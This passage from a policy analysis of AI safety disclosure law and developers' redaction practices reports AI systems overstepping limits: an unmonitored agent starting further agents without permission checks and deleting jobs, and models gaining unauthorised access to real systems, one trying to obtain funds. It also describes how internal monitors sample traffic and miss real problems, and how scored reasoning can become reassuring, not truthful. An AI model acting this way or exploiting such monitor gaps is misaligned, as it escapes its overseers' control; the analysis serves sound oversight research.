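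xAI came closer on free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the judge's reasoning. He considered the summaries to be commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. The state then has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary, a test from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision of 1980. The judge thought that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information. But he also found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point once both sides had produced evidence.

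On appeal, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology urged the Ninth Circuit to apply the more lenient *Zauderer* (1985) test for purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures. Its brief compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label and accuses xAI of inconsistency for rejecting that comparison after using it at the hearing to support its trade-secret claim. The accusation isn't quite fair, because an ingredient list can be both ordinary commercial speech and valuable property, and the state lost *Reilly* on the property argument.

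The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge at a hearing on 18 November 2026, and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

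### What the cases mean for redaction clauses

A redaction clause removes most of the takings problem, because a state that lets a company redact its trade secrets isn't forcing the company to disclose them. Sokhansanj calls SB 53's provisions a "safety valve" for this reason. A dispute could still arise if the Attorney General sued over a redacted failure rate, arguing that it was never a trade secret. The developer might then claim that forcing it to publish the rate would be a taking, and the state could cite the *Monsanto* footnote on harmful side effects in response.

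The redaction clause does less to protect a law against free-speech claims. A developer can redact a trade secret, but it must still publish a framework describing how it approaches catastrophic risk, which involves more judgment than listing datasets. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports would reveal their opinions on contested subjects. A developer could argue that its views on AI catastrophe are just as contested. The state's best reply is that SB 53 only makes a company describe its own practices, in its own words, and lets it commit to very little. Sokhansanj warned that if courts accepted xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer*, both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be in doubt.

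If a disclosure law has no redaction clause, the strength of a takings claim depends largely on when the developer trained or released the model. AB 2013 applies to models that companies released before the legislature passed it in 2024, when they had no reason to expect that they would have to describe their data, and Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen the claim. A developer that trained a model after the law passed knew the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. That argument against the claim should work in the Ninth Circuit, but a court in Massachusetts might reject it under *Reilly*, unless the Supreme Court takes the Oregon case and settles the question nationally.

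A legislature could also allow trade-secret redactions for architecture, filtering methods and exact compute, but forbid them for failure rates, numbers of red-team attempts and findings of bad behaviour. The state's defence under the *Monsanto* footnote is strongest for the second group, because the developer's loss would come mainly from customers learning about the product. California and New York don't make this distinction and let the developer decide whether a failure rate counts as a trade secret.

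Confidential filing raises fewer constitutional problems, because a secret that a company shares with an official who must keep it is still a secret. But if California later decided to publish the internal-use summaries that developers had already sent to Cal OES, the developers could demand compensation for any trade secrets in them. They could argue that SB 53's exemption from the public records act was a promise of confidentiality, like the one in the pesticide statute between 1972 and 1978. The state could reply that an exemption from records requests isn't a promise never to publish. It would have a much stronger case if it announced the change first and applied it only to new filings.

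## When does publishing safety evidence create a security risk?

A developer that can't justify a redaction as a trade secret may still be able to justify it on security grounds, which California, New York and the EU Code also accept. A security redaction should protect the public rather than the developer, so the developer needs to explain who could use the redacted text to cause harm, and how, whereas for a trade secret it should show that the information is valuable to rivals.

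Swire (2006) argues in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that the incentives to disclose depend on whether disclosure helps or hurts security and, largely independently, on whether it helps or hurts the company's competitive position. For example, the phrases that trigger a safety filter would help an attacker but probably wouldn't interest a rival much, while an efficient network design would interest every rival but do little for someone trying to make a weapon. Developers have a reason to present commercial redactions as security redactions, because outsiders can't easily disprove a danger that nobody will describe to them. One useful check is whether the developer would still redact the information if it had no competitors.

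Industry guidance doesn't always separate security reasons for withholding information from commercial ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025. The document sorts information from biology tests into what developers can publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. The Forum puts details of training data in the private tier because of "misuse risks, proprietary concerns, and attention hazards". A reader who learns only that training data is private can't tell which of the three reasons applied.

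### What could help an attacker?

A security ground for withholding evidence has to be narrow to be meaningful, because almost any true fact could help someone do harm. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information may cause harm. It singles out hazards "of concern", which someone could misuse with little or no modification to threaten, for example, public health or national security. A working recipe for a pathogen fits this narrower definition, but a test score or sample size doesn't.

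The Frontier Model Forum also worries about attention hazards, where a report raises awareness of how to misuse AI. This concern has some merit if a test reveals a route to a weapon that few people had thought of. But a developer could use it to justify hiding nearly any bad result, and the public has the most reason to know about bad results. It is a weak reason to hide the general fact that a model is good at biology, because users can discover that for themselves.

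Test questions about biology and chemistry are among the most sensitive material in a safety evaluation, and the answer key is even more sensitive because it explains how to get past the hard steps. But a developer can usually convey what a question was like, and roughly how demanding it was, without revealing anything a reader could use in a laboratory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for such tests and illustrates it with an invented question and answer. The example describes the type of task, blacks out the pathogen and the method, and gives the approximate length of the missing text, such as 600 words for four steps. It also places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

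Developers can describe their safeguards by type without much risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) already describes the types they can use against biological misuse. Attackers would gain far more from the exact wording that a filter catches, or from an attack that still works. An overall failure rate is much less useful to them. Someone who reads that 1% of attempts succeed learns that repeated attempts may work, but they could learn that by trying.

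Some measures that protect model weights, such as Anthropic's decoys, depend on secrecy, but access controls that would fail as soon as a thief read about them offer little protection. A developer can say what kind of attacker its measures should stop, and whether outside testers broke in, while withholding the network layout and any weakness it hasn't fixed. It can also say which attackers it doesn't expect to stop. That would be very useful to readers deciding whether to trust the developer with a dangerous model, and of little use to a foreign intelligence service.

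Developers usually can't choose to publish classified test material. If a government agency tests a model on classified questions, the law forbids the developer to reveal them, and its own staff may never see them. Both SB 53 and the EU Code allow redactions for this reason. The developer can ask the agency for permission to publish that the test took place, its general subject, and whether the result changed the decision to release the model. It can also run a second test based on open literature and report that one in more detail.

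### The case against secrecy

Many computer security experts would distrust a defence that depends on secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how this view won out after decades of argument with industry. They accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but argue that relying on secrecy as the main protection gives the owner false confidence and, over the years, produces weaker designs because fewer people look for mistakes.

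The main evidence is how cryptographers themselves work. The US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through public competitions. Every entrant must publish its full design, and anyone may attack it. Researchers broke one leading candidate, SIKE, which was meant to withstand quantum computers. If a company had secretly built the same design into its products, the flaw would still have been there, and perhaps only an attacker would have found it.

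Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that publishing software code improves security only when someone studies it and the developers fix bugs promptly. By the same reasoning, an AI developer gains little from publishing its test methods if no independent biologist reads them, or if it ignores the biologists who do.

Hall and colleagues also describe how companies and public bodies published "anonymised" datasets, including Netflix viewing histories, and researchers then showed how to identify the people in them. Experts had voiced doubts for years, but organisations became more careful only after researchers published working attacks. This is a good reason to publish flaws, but also to think carefully before publishing anything that stays dangerous, because nobody could take back the datasets.

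The comparison with disclosing software flaws is weakest for dangerous knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders but that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own work. The balance depends, among other things, on whether adequate defences are possible and whether others would discover the same thing anyway. A software company can write a patch within days or weeks. If somebody publishes a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, the defence may be a vaccine that takes years to develop, and no one can withdraw the method.

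Flaws in AI safeguards fall somewhere between the two. When a researcher finds a way past a hosted chatbot's filter, the developer can change the filter for all users, though similar tricks may still work. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can't fix their copies. So publishing the same flaw could be safe for one model and dangerous for another.

Tests also lose value when they become public, a problem with no close equivalent in ordinary software. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces VirBench, a benchmark for AI systems that work with virus data. Its creators invite researchers to request access to the full question set but haven't published it, as models might train on the questions and recall the answers instead of working them out. The concern is accurate measurement rather than commercial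 interests or, strictly, security, because a model that had memorised a test of dangerous knowledge would look more capable than it is. SB 53's grounds for redaction don't include protecting a test from leaking, although a developer might argue that public safety covers it. This gap matters little in practice, since the act doesn't require anyone to publish test questions.

### Four levels of disclosure

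If the only options were to publish everything or nothing, a lot of harmless evidence would be lost. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a ladder with four levels of disclosure, which was designed for research papers but fits safety documents well.

A hypothetical developer, Cedar, tests a new model on 150 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. The model gets 93 right, or 62%, and human specialists average 48%. Cedar had decided beforehand to add stronger safeguards if the model beat the specialists.

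| Level | What Navaie would release | What Cedar releases |
|---|---|---|
| **L0: public** | Code, data where the law allows, the test procedure and overall results | How virologists wrote and scored the questions, the number of questions, both scores, the threshold, and whether the model's refusals were on |
| **L1: public with redactions** | The same kind of material, without dangerous prompts, weights or attack details, plus a logged reason | Two sample questions with the organism and technique blacked out, and a note on their length and difficulty |
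| **L2: controlled access** | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to terms | All 150 questions, the answer key and the model's answers, to a government AI institute |
| **L3: delayed release** | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material itself later | A trick that got past Cedar's filter during testing, which Cedar mentions now and describes after fixing it |

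Cedar uses all four levels for one evaluation because its parts carry different risks. A reader can see from the public parts alone that the model beat the specialists and that Cedar crossed its own threshold. Knowing that there were 150 questions, the reader can also work out that the 62% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. The reader can't check whether the questions resemble the hard parts of real weapons work, so somebody at the institute has to. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer's own report include the outside body's statement.

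Controlled access is useful only if someone uses it. In a pilot study, Navaie examined 10 papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. The sample was tiny and he coded it alone, but the upper end of his 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check was only 28%.

The Frontier Model Forum would let the level of detail depend on the test result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, the Forum's guidance allows researchers to publish only something as general as the overall risk level. Some experts the Forum cites want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability, because a safety argument may rest on that claim. Together, these ideas would leave the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. Cedar's case suggests that most of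 the evidence could still be published. The model's correct answers become more sensitive when it does well, but the number of questions and the specialists' average are harmless to publish whatever the score.

There is some evidence that developers can safely publish details of how they test models and interpret the results. In drafting a reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and changed or dropped any requirement that reviewers flagged as potentially sensitive. The remaining 28 requirements include reporting the number of questions, the scoring method, the safeguards active during testing, the comparison with human performance, the uncertainty in the results, and what finding would have changed the developer's conclusion. Company staff could object to any requirement, so the list probably errs on the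 side of caution. However, the standard covers only question-based tests in biology and chemistry, and developers can withhold a listed item if they give it to an independent body that vouches for it.

### When should delayed material come out?

Delayed publication is normal in computer security. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the company about a flaw privately and publishes it after the company has had time to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests something similar for weaknesses in models, which would be shared more widely after a fix or a set period such as 12 months.

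A fixed period of secrecy suits a flaw in a filter much better than it suits a dangerous method, because after a year the filter has probably changed but the method still works. If the developer instead promises to publish "when it is safe", it may never decide that it is. Navaie would require a date or condition for reconsidering each restriction. The review may end with another refusal, and for some of Cedar's questions it probably always will. But there is no longer a reason for secrecy if other scientists have since published the same technique, or if Cedar has stopped using a harmless question.

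SB 53 has no such requirement, and it doesn't make a developer restore redacted text once the danger has passed.

### Who should decide?

The developer usually makes the first decision about what to redact, and it has commercial reasons to redact too much. Navaie would give the decision to a committee that includes someone unaffiliated with the study and an outside expert. When the knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. For claims that justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes.

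The committee would have to record who could misuse the material and at what scale, how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a smaller redaction or controlled access would prevent it, which level applies, and when to review the decision. A public log would then list the kind of material withheld, the level, the review date and the members who signed. Anyone could challenge the decision, though without having read the withheld text, and a committee with at least half new members would reconsider it. These rules would make it much harder to disguise a commercial redaction as a security one, because a named person would have to sign a description of the attacker.

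Expert committees also have problems. In 2011, teams in the United States and the Netherlands independently engineered mutant H5N1 bird flu viruses. A US advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out details needed to repeat the work, then reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. Atanda and colleagues describe later American reviews of risky biology as slow and opaque, and cite the board's finding that the older policies had covered only a small fraction of the relevant work. Their framework for RAND sorts projects into four risk categories on a grid of probability and impact, and an independent reviewer checks the judgments. They acknowledge that it relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short.

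AI developers often finish their tests just before a launch, so a committee that first met that week would either delay the release or approve whatever it saw. But developers often use the same test on one model after another, so the committee could decide most of what to publish when the developer designs the test. For example, it could agree to keep the test questions private and to publish the method, sample size and scores whatever the result. Only surprises, such as a new way around the filter, would need a decision at launch.

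## What do published safety documents leave out?

Anthropic has published several long risk assessments since October 2025, and its explanations for redactions have changed over that time. In a pilot report that month, Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that would make misuse more likely, or that would reveal commercial information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic used almost the same words in its February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can't tell from such a general note whether a particular redaction was made to prevent misuse or to protect commercial information.

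The company's current policy is better for readers in one way and worse in another. Anthropic now promises to disclose that each redaction exists, and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". But it lists four grounds for cutting text, and adds that there may be others:

- legal obligations, including contracts with other companies
- intellectual property, including any "confidential business information"
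- public safety
- personal privacy

California's SB 53 wouldn't allow all of these grounds for redaction. It permits cuts only for the reasons it lists, which don't include a company's contracts or general business confidentiality. It also requires companies to describe what they cut, as far as they can without revealing the secret. Anthropic can use the longer list because it addresses SB 53 in separate documents, and its website names a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the policy. The redactions in a risk report therefore show what Anthropic does voluntarily, not how it handles cuts governed by California law.

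Some of the marked cuts are large. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) marks a whole appendix as redacted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it read a version of the chapter on automated research with five passages that the public version lacks.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

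Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and covers events up to 15 July. The company analysed three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that the list isn't exhaustive.

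Cyberattacks are the obvious omission from Anthropic's risk report. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, accepts that there is an argument for leaving them out, since they may not be catastrophic on their own, but still calls the choice odd. The omission is odder because Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

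Anthropic also disclosed a good deal that no law obviously required. It revealed an unreleased internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. It also described how it monitors its staff's use of its models, in far more detail than either of the invented developers, Alder and Birch. According to thezvi, one Claude model checks the output of most internal users, and a newer one checks a 25% sample of the traffic in which a model might take a consequential action through the most common coding tools. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the real problems. Staff read roughly 50 of the remaining records a week.

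Those figures give critics specific things to question. Fifty records a week is very few for a company whose models write most of its code, and a filter that drops most real problems in some categories is a serious weakness if the misses follow a pattern. Anthropic conceded that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps. Future models may read the published details, but the company evidently decided that this risk was tolerable. Its disclosure will make it harder for other developers to argue that every figure about an internal monitor is too dangerous to publish.

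Anthropic redacted one incident from the report entirely. Before publication, it gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but objected to the redaction of the incident, which it considered among the most informative about model alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

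Claude's criticism is weak evidence that the redaction was unjustified. Claude is the company's own product, its review took 24 minutes, and outsiders can't read the missing text. But Claude had seen the incident, and Anthropic published the criticism against its own interest and called it fair. The company added that, given more time, it would have been worthwhile to address Claude's other two criticisms in more detail, one of which was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The incident remained redacted. Claude also wrote that the decision to raise the risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company", which finished reports rarely mention.

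A redaction mark shows readers that something is missing, but without the review, which Anthropic also published, they wouldn't know that this incident may be material. The redaction didn't by itself require Anthropic to bring in an outside reviewer. Its policy requires one if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Anthropic says no model has reached the threshold, and thezvi notes that the Trust hadn't asked.

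### Gaps that the developer didn't know about

A safety document can also leave something out unintentionally. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached any reviewer.

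Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed in the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that it made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

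In February, Anthropic rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as "very low" while this gap was still open. It now acknowledges that its report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has revised the rating to "low". Stricter limits on redaction would not have helped readers at the time, because the report never mentioned the gap. An outside reviewer with the full document would probably have missed it too, unless they had asked which of the company's systems the filters covered.

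A similar problem affects the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers check for signs of deception. If the training process scores that text, a model can learn to write reassuring reasoning whatever it is actually doing. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally scored the chain of thought in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. After earlier fixes, it had believed that almost all such errors were gone, but then it found more. Any earlier argument that relied on those models' reasoning may have been weaker than Anthropic knew when it published it.

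Corrections can reveal smaller gaps. Anthropic released its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview in April and amended it three days later to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. The claim about testing was part of the case for safety, and readers of the first version could not tell that it was too broad. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a correction replaced a limit of one million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) with no limit. This matters because a model that can work for longer often scores higher. Anthropic listed both changes at the front of the documents.

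Readers can also miss a change in the standard itself. Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons used to cover models that can "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic judges that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. Someone who reads only the latest policy and report would learn that the models fall below the current threshold, but would need the older policy to see that the same finding might have met the old threshold.

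### The other developers

For the late-2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' frameworks with the EU Code's measures on matters such as auditing, oversight and transparency. It found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai does have a written policy of notifying only a regulator when a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. The table gives the Institute's findings for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, based on the frameworks they had published by then.

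| Developer and framework | Stated terms for redaction | Topics missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | May redact published summaries for security or proprietary reasons | No written duty to tell any outside body if a model exceeds its unacceptable-risk threshold |
| **Google DeepMind**, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | None recorded | Internal reporting channels and protection from retaliation; when it would inform outside organisations other than governments |
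| **Meta**, Frontier AI Framework, July 2025 | None recorded | Audits; who sits on the leadership team that approves a release; protection from retaliation |
| **xAI**, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | May redact for public safety, national security or intellectual property | Audits; any oversight body; how it decides whether to release a model |

OpenAI and xAI both reserve the right to redact, but the Institute records no promise from either to mark or explain each cut. All four frameworks predate SB 53, which has required developers to describe their redactions since January 2026. The law does less about topics that a framework omits entirely. Few readers would notice, for example, that Meta's framework doesn't mention audits. The Institute found this omission by checking for each of the EU Code's measures.

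Some of these gaps may have innocent explanations. Google DeepMind commits to sharing information with government authorities, in strict confidence, when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. Its public documents may contain little on a subject because officials get the details. Outsiders can't tell whether this is the reason or the company has neglected the subject.

### What the measurements count

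Independent measurements of openness are among the better tools for finding omissions because they work from a checklist. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers on how many of a long list of questions they answer openly. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point on the first question for disclosing how it acquires training data. The evidence is a passage in the Claude 4 system card that names public web pages, data from third parties, contractors, users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

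The passage also describes the data as a "proprietary mix", and it earns the point without indicating how much came from each source. This scoring is reasonable, since finer distinctions would be harder to apply consistently, but a company can score high by addressing many subjects without covering any of them thoroughly. The index's scores for safeguards likewise measure how much companies disclose about their safeguards, not how well the safeguards work.

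A checklist can reveal omissions that a reader would miss. A reader would notice only Alder's gap, but both Alder and Birch would score zero on an index item for the miss rate of an internal monitor. Someone has to think of each item first, though, and it is hard to imagine anyone including one on whether the biological filters ran on a contractor platform.

Comparisons with the EU Code have similar limits. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies, so more than half of the companies could have written nothing on a given measure. Stelling and colleagues stress that their work doesn't indicate legal compliance. Public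 documents couldn't show this, because companies send the AI Office most of the evidence that the Code requires. A company could have an excellent Model Report and a poor public record, or the reverse.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers what companies promise, so it can't show whether they kept those promises. For example, xAI stated in its framework that it intends to publish information about its internal use of AI. That goes further than the commitments the Institute recorded for the other three companies, but the framework doesn't show whether xAI has published any of this information.

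### Models used inside the company

Internal use of models is probably the most important subject that published documents cover in little detail. Outsiders can test a released model, but not one that a company uses only in its own research. The rules don't require much public disclosure either, because under both SB 53 and the EU Code companies send the details to officials in confidence.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither text specifies what a useful disclosure would contain, and propose a list. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, or maintaining the systems that train and run models. Other researchers had limited the term to models available only inside the company. The wider definition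 also covers released models that companies use for this work, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic uses for automated reviews of code changes.

The full list has questions about what the models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards apply, and how the company governs their use. Several ask for numbers, such as the share of the company's internal computing that goes to these models, averaged over the previous month, or how long the models typically run without a person steering them. Since companies might resist the whole list, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions that they think offer significant benefit at little cost:

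1. Which concerning behaviours does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond to them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

Anthropic's August report largely answers the first three questions. The company listed what its monitors look for, including sabotage of a task, deception of the user and attempts to avoid observation. It also tested whether its models could find the root cause of problems that its own staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. On the fourth question, thezvi inferred from the company's description of automated code review that people no longer do most of the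 reviewing, but confirming this would require a published proportion.

Charnock and colleagues expect companies to object that such disclosures give away commercial secrets, since details of computing power and model families might reveal a new training run well before release. They suggest companies could publish a normalised figure, or tell regulators first and the public after a short delay. They also worry that rivals who saw a large shift towards internal use might speed up their own research. They would let companies report figures that might have that effect only to regulators, or to outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement.

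The security objection to disclosure is that describing a monitor helps people evade it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can fairly safely describe the training methods that shape a model's behaviour. For the specific safeguards that catch violations, they recommend giving the public a general account and trusted outsiders the full details. They cite a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. According to thezvi, Anthropic said none was "as severe as the ones we were already aware of".

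Reputation is a harder problem. A company may not want anyone to know that its safeguards are weak, and the prospect of publishing bad findings may discourage it from looking for them. Charnock and colleagues answer that a confidential review limits the embarrassment and that a company gains by finding its faults early, though they admit that such a review can't stop a regulator from being alarmed. This may be enough to get the findings to officials, but it does little for the public, because a company would share its most embarrassing findings only in confidence.

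One proposal would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, in a document separate from the system card. A system card comes out only with a new model, so it could miss research use unrelated to that model. The reports could be short when little has changed, and companies could base them on the confidential summaries they already have to write for California and New York, which should keep the extra burden small.

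Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could easily verify these reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because officials can check later claims against a published document. This seems optimistic. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would cover a false claim about internal use, but a company that keeps quiet, as Birch did, leaves no record to check.

Anthropic's own policy lets the company decide which internal models to tell the public about. Its risk reports must cover a model used only internally if Anthropic determines that the model's risks "significantly exceed" those of models it has already reported on. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model that the company judged only slightly riskier could be left out.

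Charnock and colleagues also want companies to disclose recent incidents involving internal models. The August report includes one that SB 53 would almost certainly not have required Anthropic to report. An employee gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) an open-ended job on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't monitoring that employee's AI use. The agent started further agents, which also ran unmonitored and without the usual permission checks. It then deleted several other jobs, apparently by accident, which is how staff discovered it. Anthropic's monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such computers.

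### Late and incomplete answers

Anthropic released the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 after the model's launch, as it had announced it would, so customers could use the model before the public could read the report. Outsiders have complained more about what companies leave unanswered than about such delays. The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI concerned risk assessments that the group says never appeared. Members of Congress made the complaint against Anthropic.

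On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it explained that the models were running without cyber safeguards for testing purposes, and reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a demand for more information, and Anthropic replied on 24 August. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that, in the members' view, the company had failed to answer fully:

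- which models, tests and dates the 141,006 test runs that it reviewed covered
- whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents
- whether anyone had warned it of the danger
- what instructions the models received, and what their reasoning showed
- how one model tried to obtain funds, and how close it came to succeeding

The first question matters most for judging the others. If the 141,006 runs are all the tests in which something could have gone wrong, three incidents is a very low rate. If they are only the runs that Anthropic had records for, the true number of incidents could be higher. Careful readers disagree about what the figure counts. For example, thezvi takes it as the number of times a model had unintended internet access. Anthropic wrote in its post of 31 August that it was conducting an in-depth analysis, which also covers a fourth incident. In that incident,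 Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given it access.

SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report the three break-ins to California, since its definition of an incident mostly depends on deaths, injuries or enormous losses. The break-ins fit the EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches more closely, and the Commission has reportedly been questioning Anthropic about safety incidents. The AI Office may therefore already have answers to some of the questions on the members' list, but its duty of confidentiality would normally stop it from sharing them.

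## Can a reviewer who has read the full text vouch for the public version?

Readers can't tell whether the incident Anthropic redacted from its August 2026 report matters. An external reviewer who had read the full text could tell them without describing the incident. METR, the non-profit evaluator, has reviewed companies' safety evidence on roughly these terms since 2025. It could judge with fair confidence whether the stated reason for a redaction was true and whether the redaction was material. It could be less confident about evidence that a company had never put in the document. The companies also kept varying degrees of control over what METR could publish.

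### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic (2025) released its pilot report in October 2025 to practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It published a review by an internal team and another by METR alongside the report.

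A small METR team started work on 20 August, when Anthropic sent it a draft that showed the proposed redactions and their replacement text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also received a draft of the internal team's review, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for autonomy. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

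METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, which it called an assurance checklist. For example, Anthropic had to say whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether it knew of any reason the model's written reasoning might be misleading. One item asked it to confirm that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for estimating the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. That item makes it much harder to leave things out. Birch, the invented developer, could omit its monitor's miss rate from its framework without lying, but if a reviewer asked it to confirm that it had shared everything important about its monitors, it would have to reveal the rate, lie or refuse to answer.

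METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. To check them, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had conducted only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist still uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the public version, it acknowledged that internal miscommunications on the subject had become clear only because of METR's questions.

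### Four criteria for judging a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well as the argument, as long as its comments revealed nothing confidential. METR used four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | What kind of text did the company cut, and how much? | Relatively small cuts, on data filtering, training methods, differences between model generations and internal research |
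| **Justification** | Does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gave in public? | Yes. The cuts fit the two stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information |
| **Balance** | Do the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency? | Yes. Publishing the text would have brought little benefit, or done harm |
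| **Materiality** | Do the cuts bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Two cuts were material to METR's assessment |
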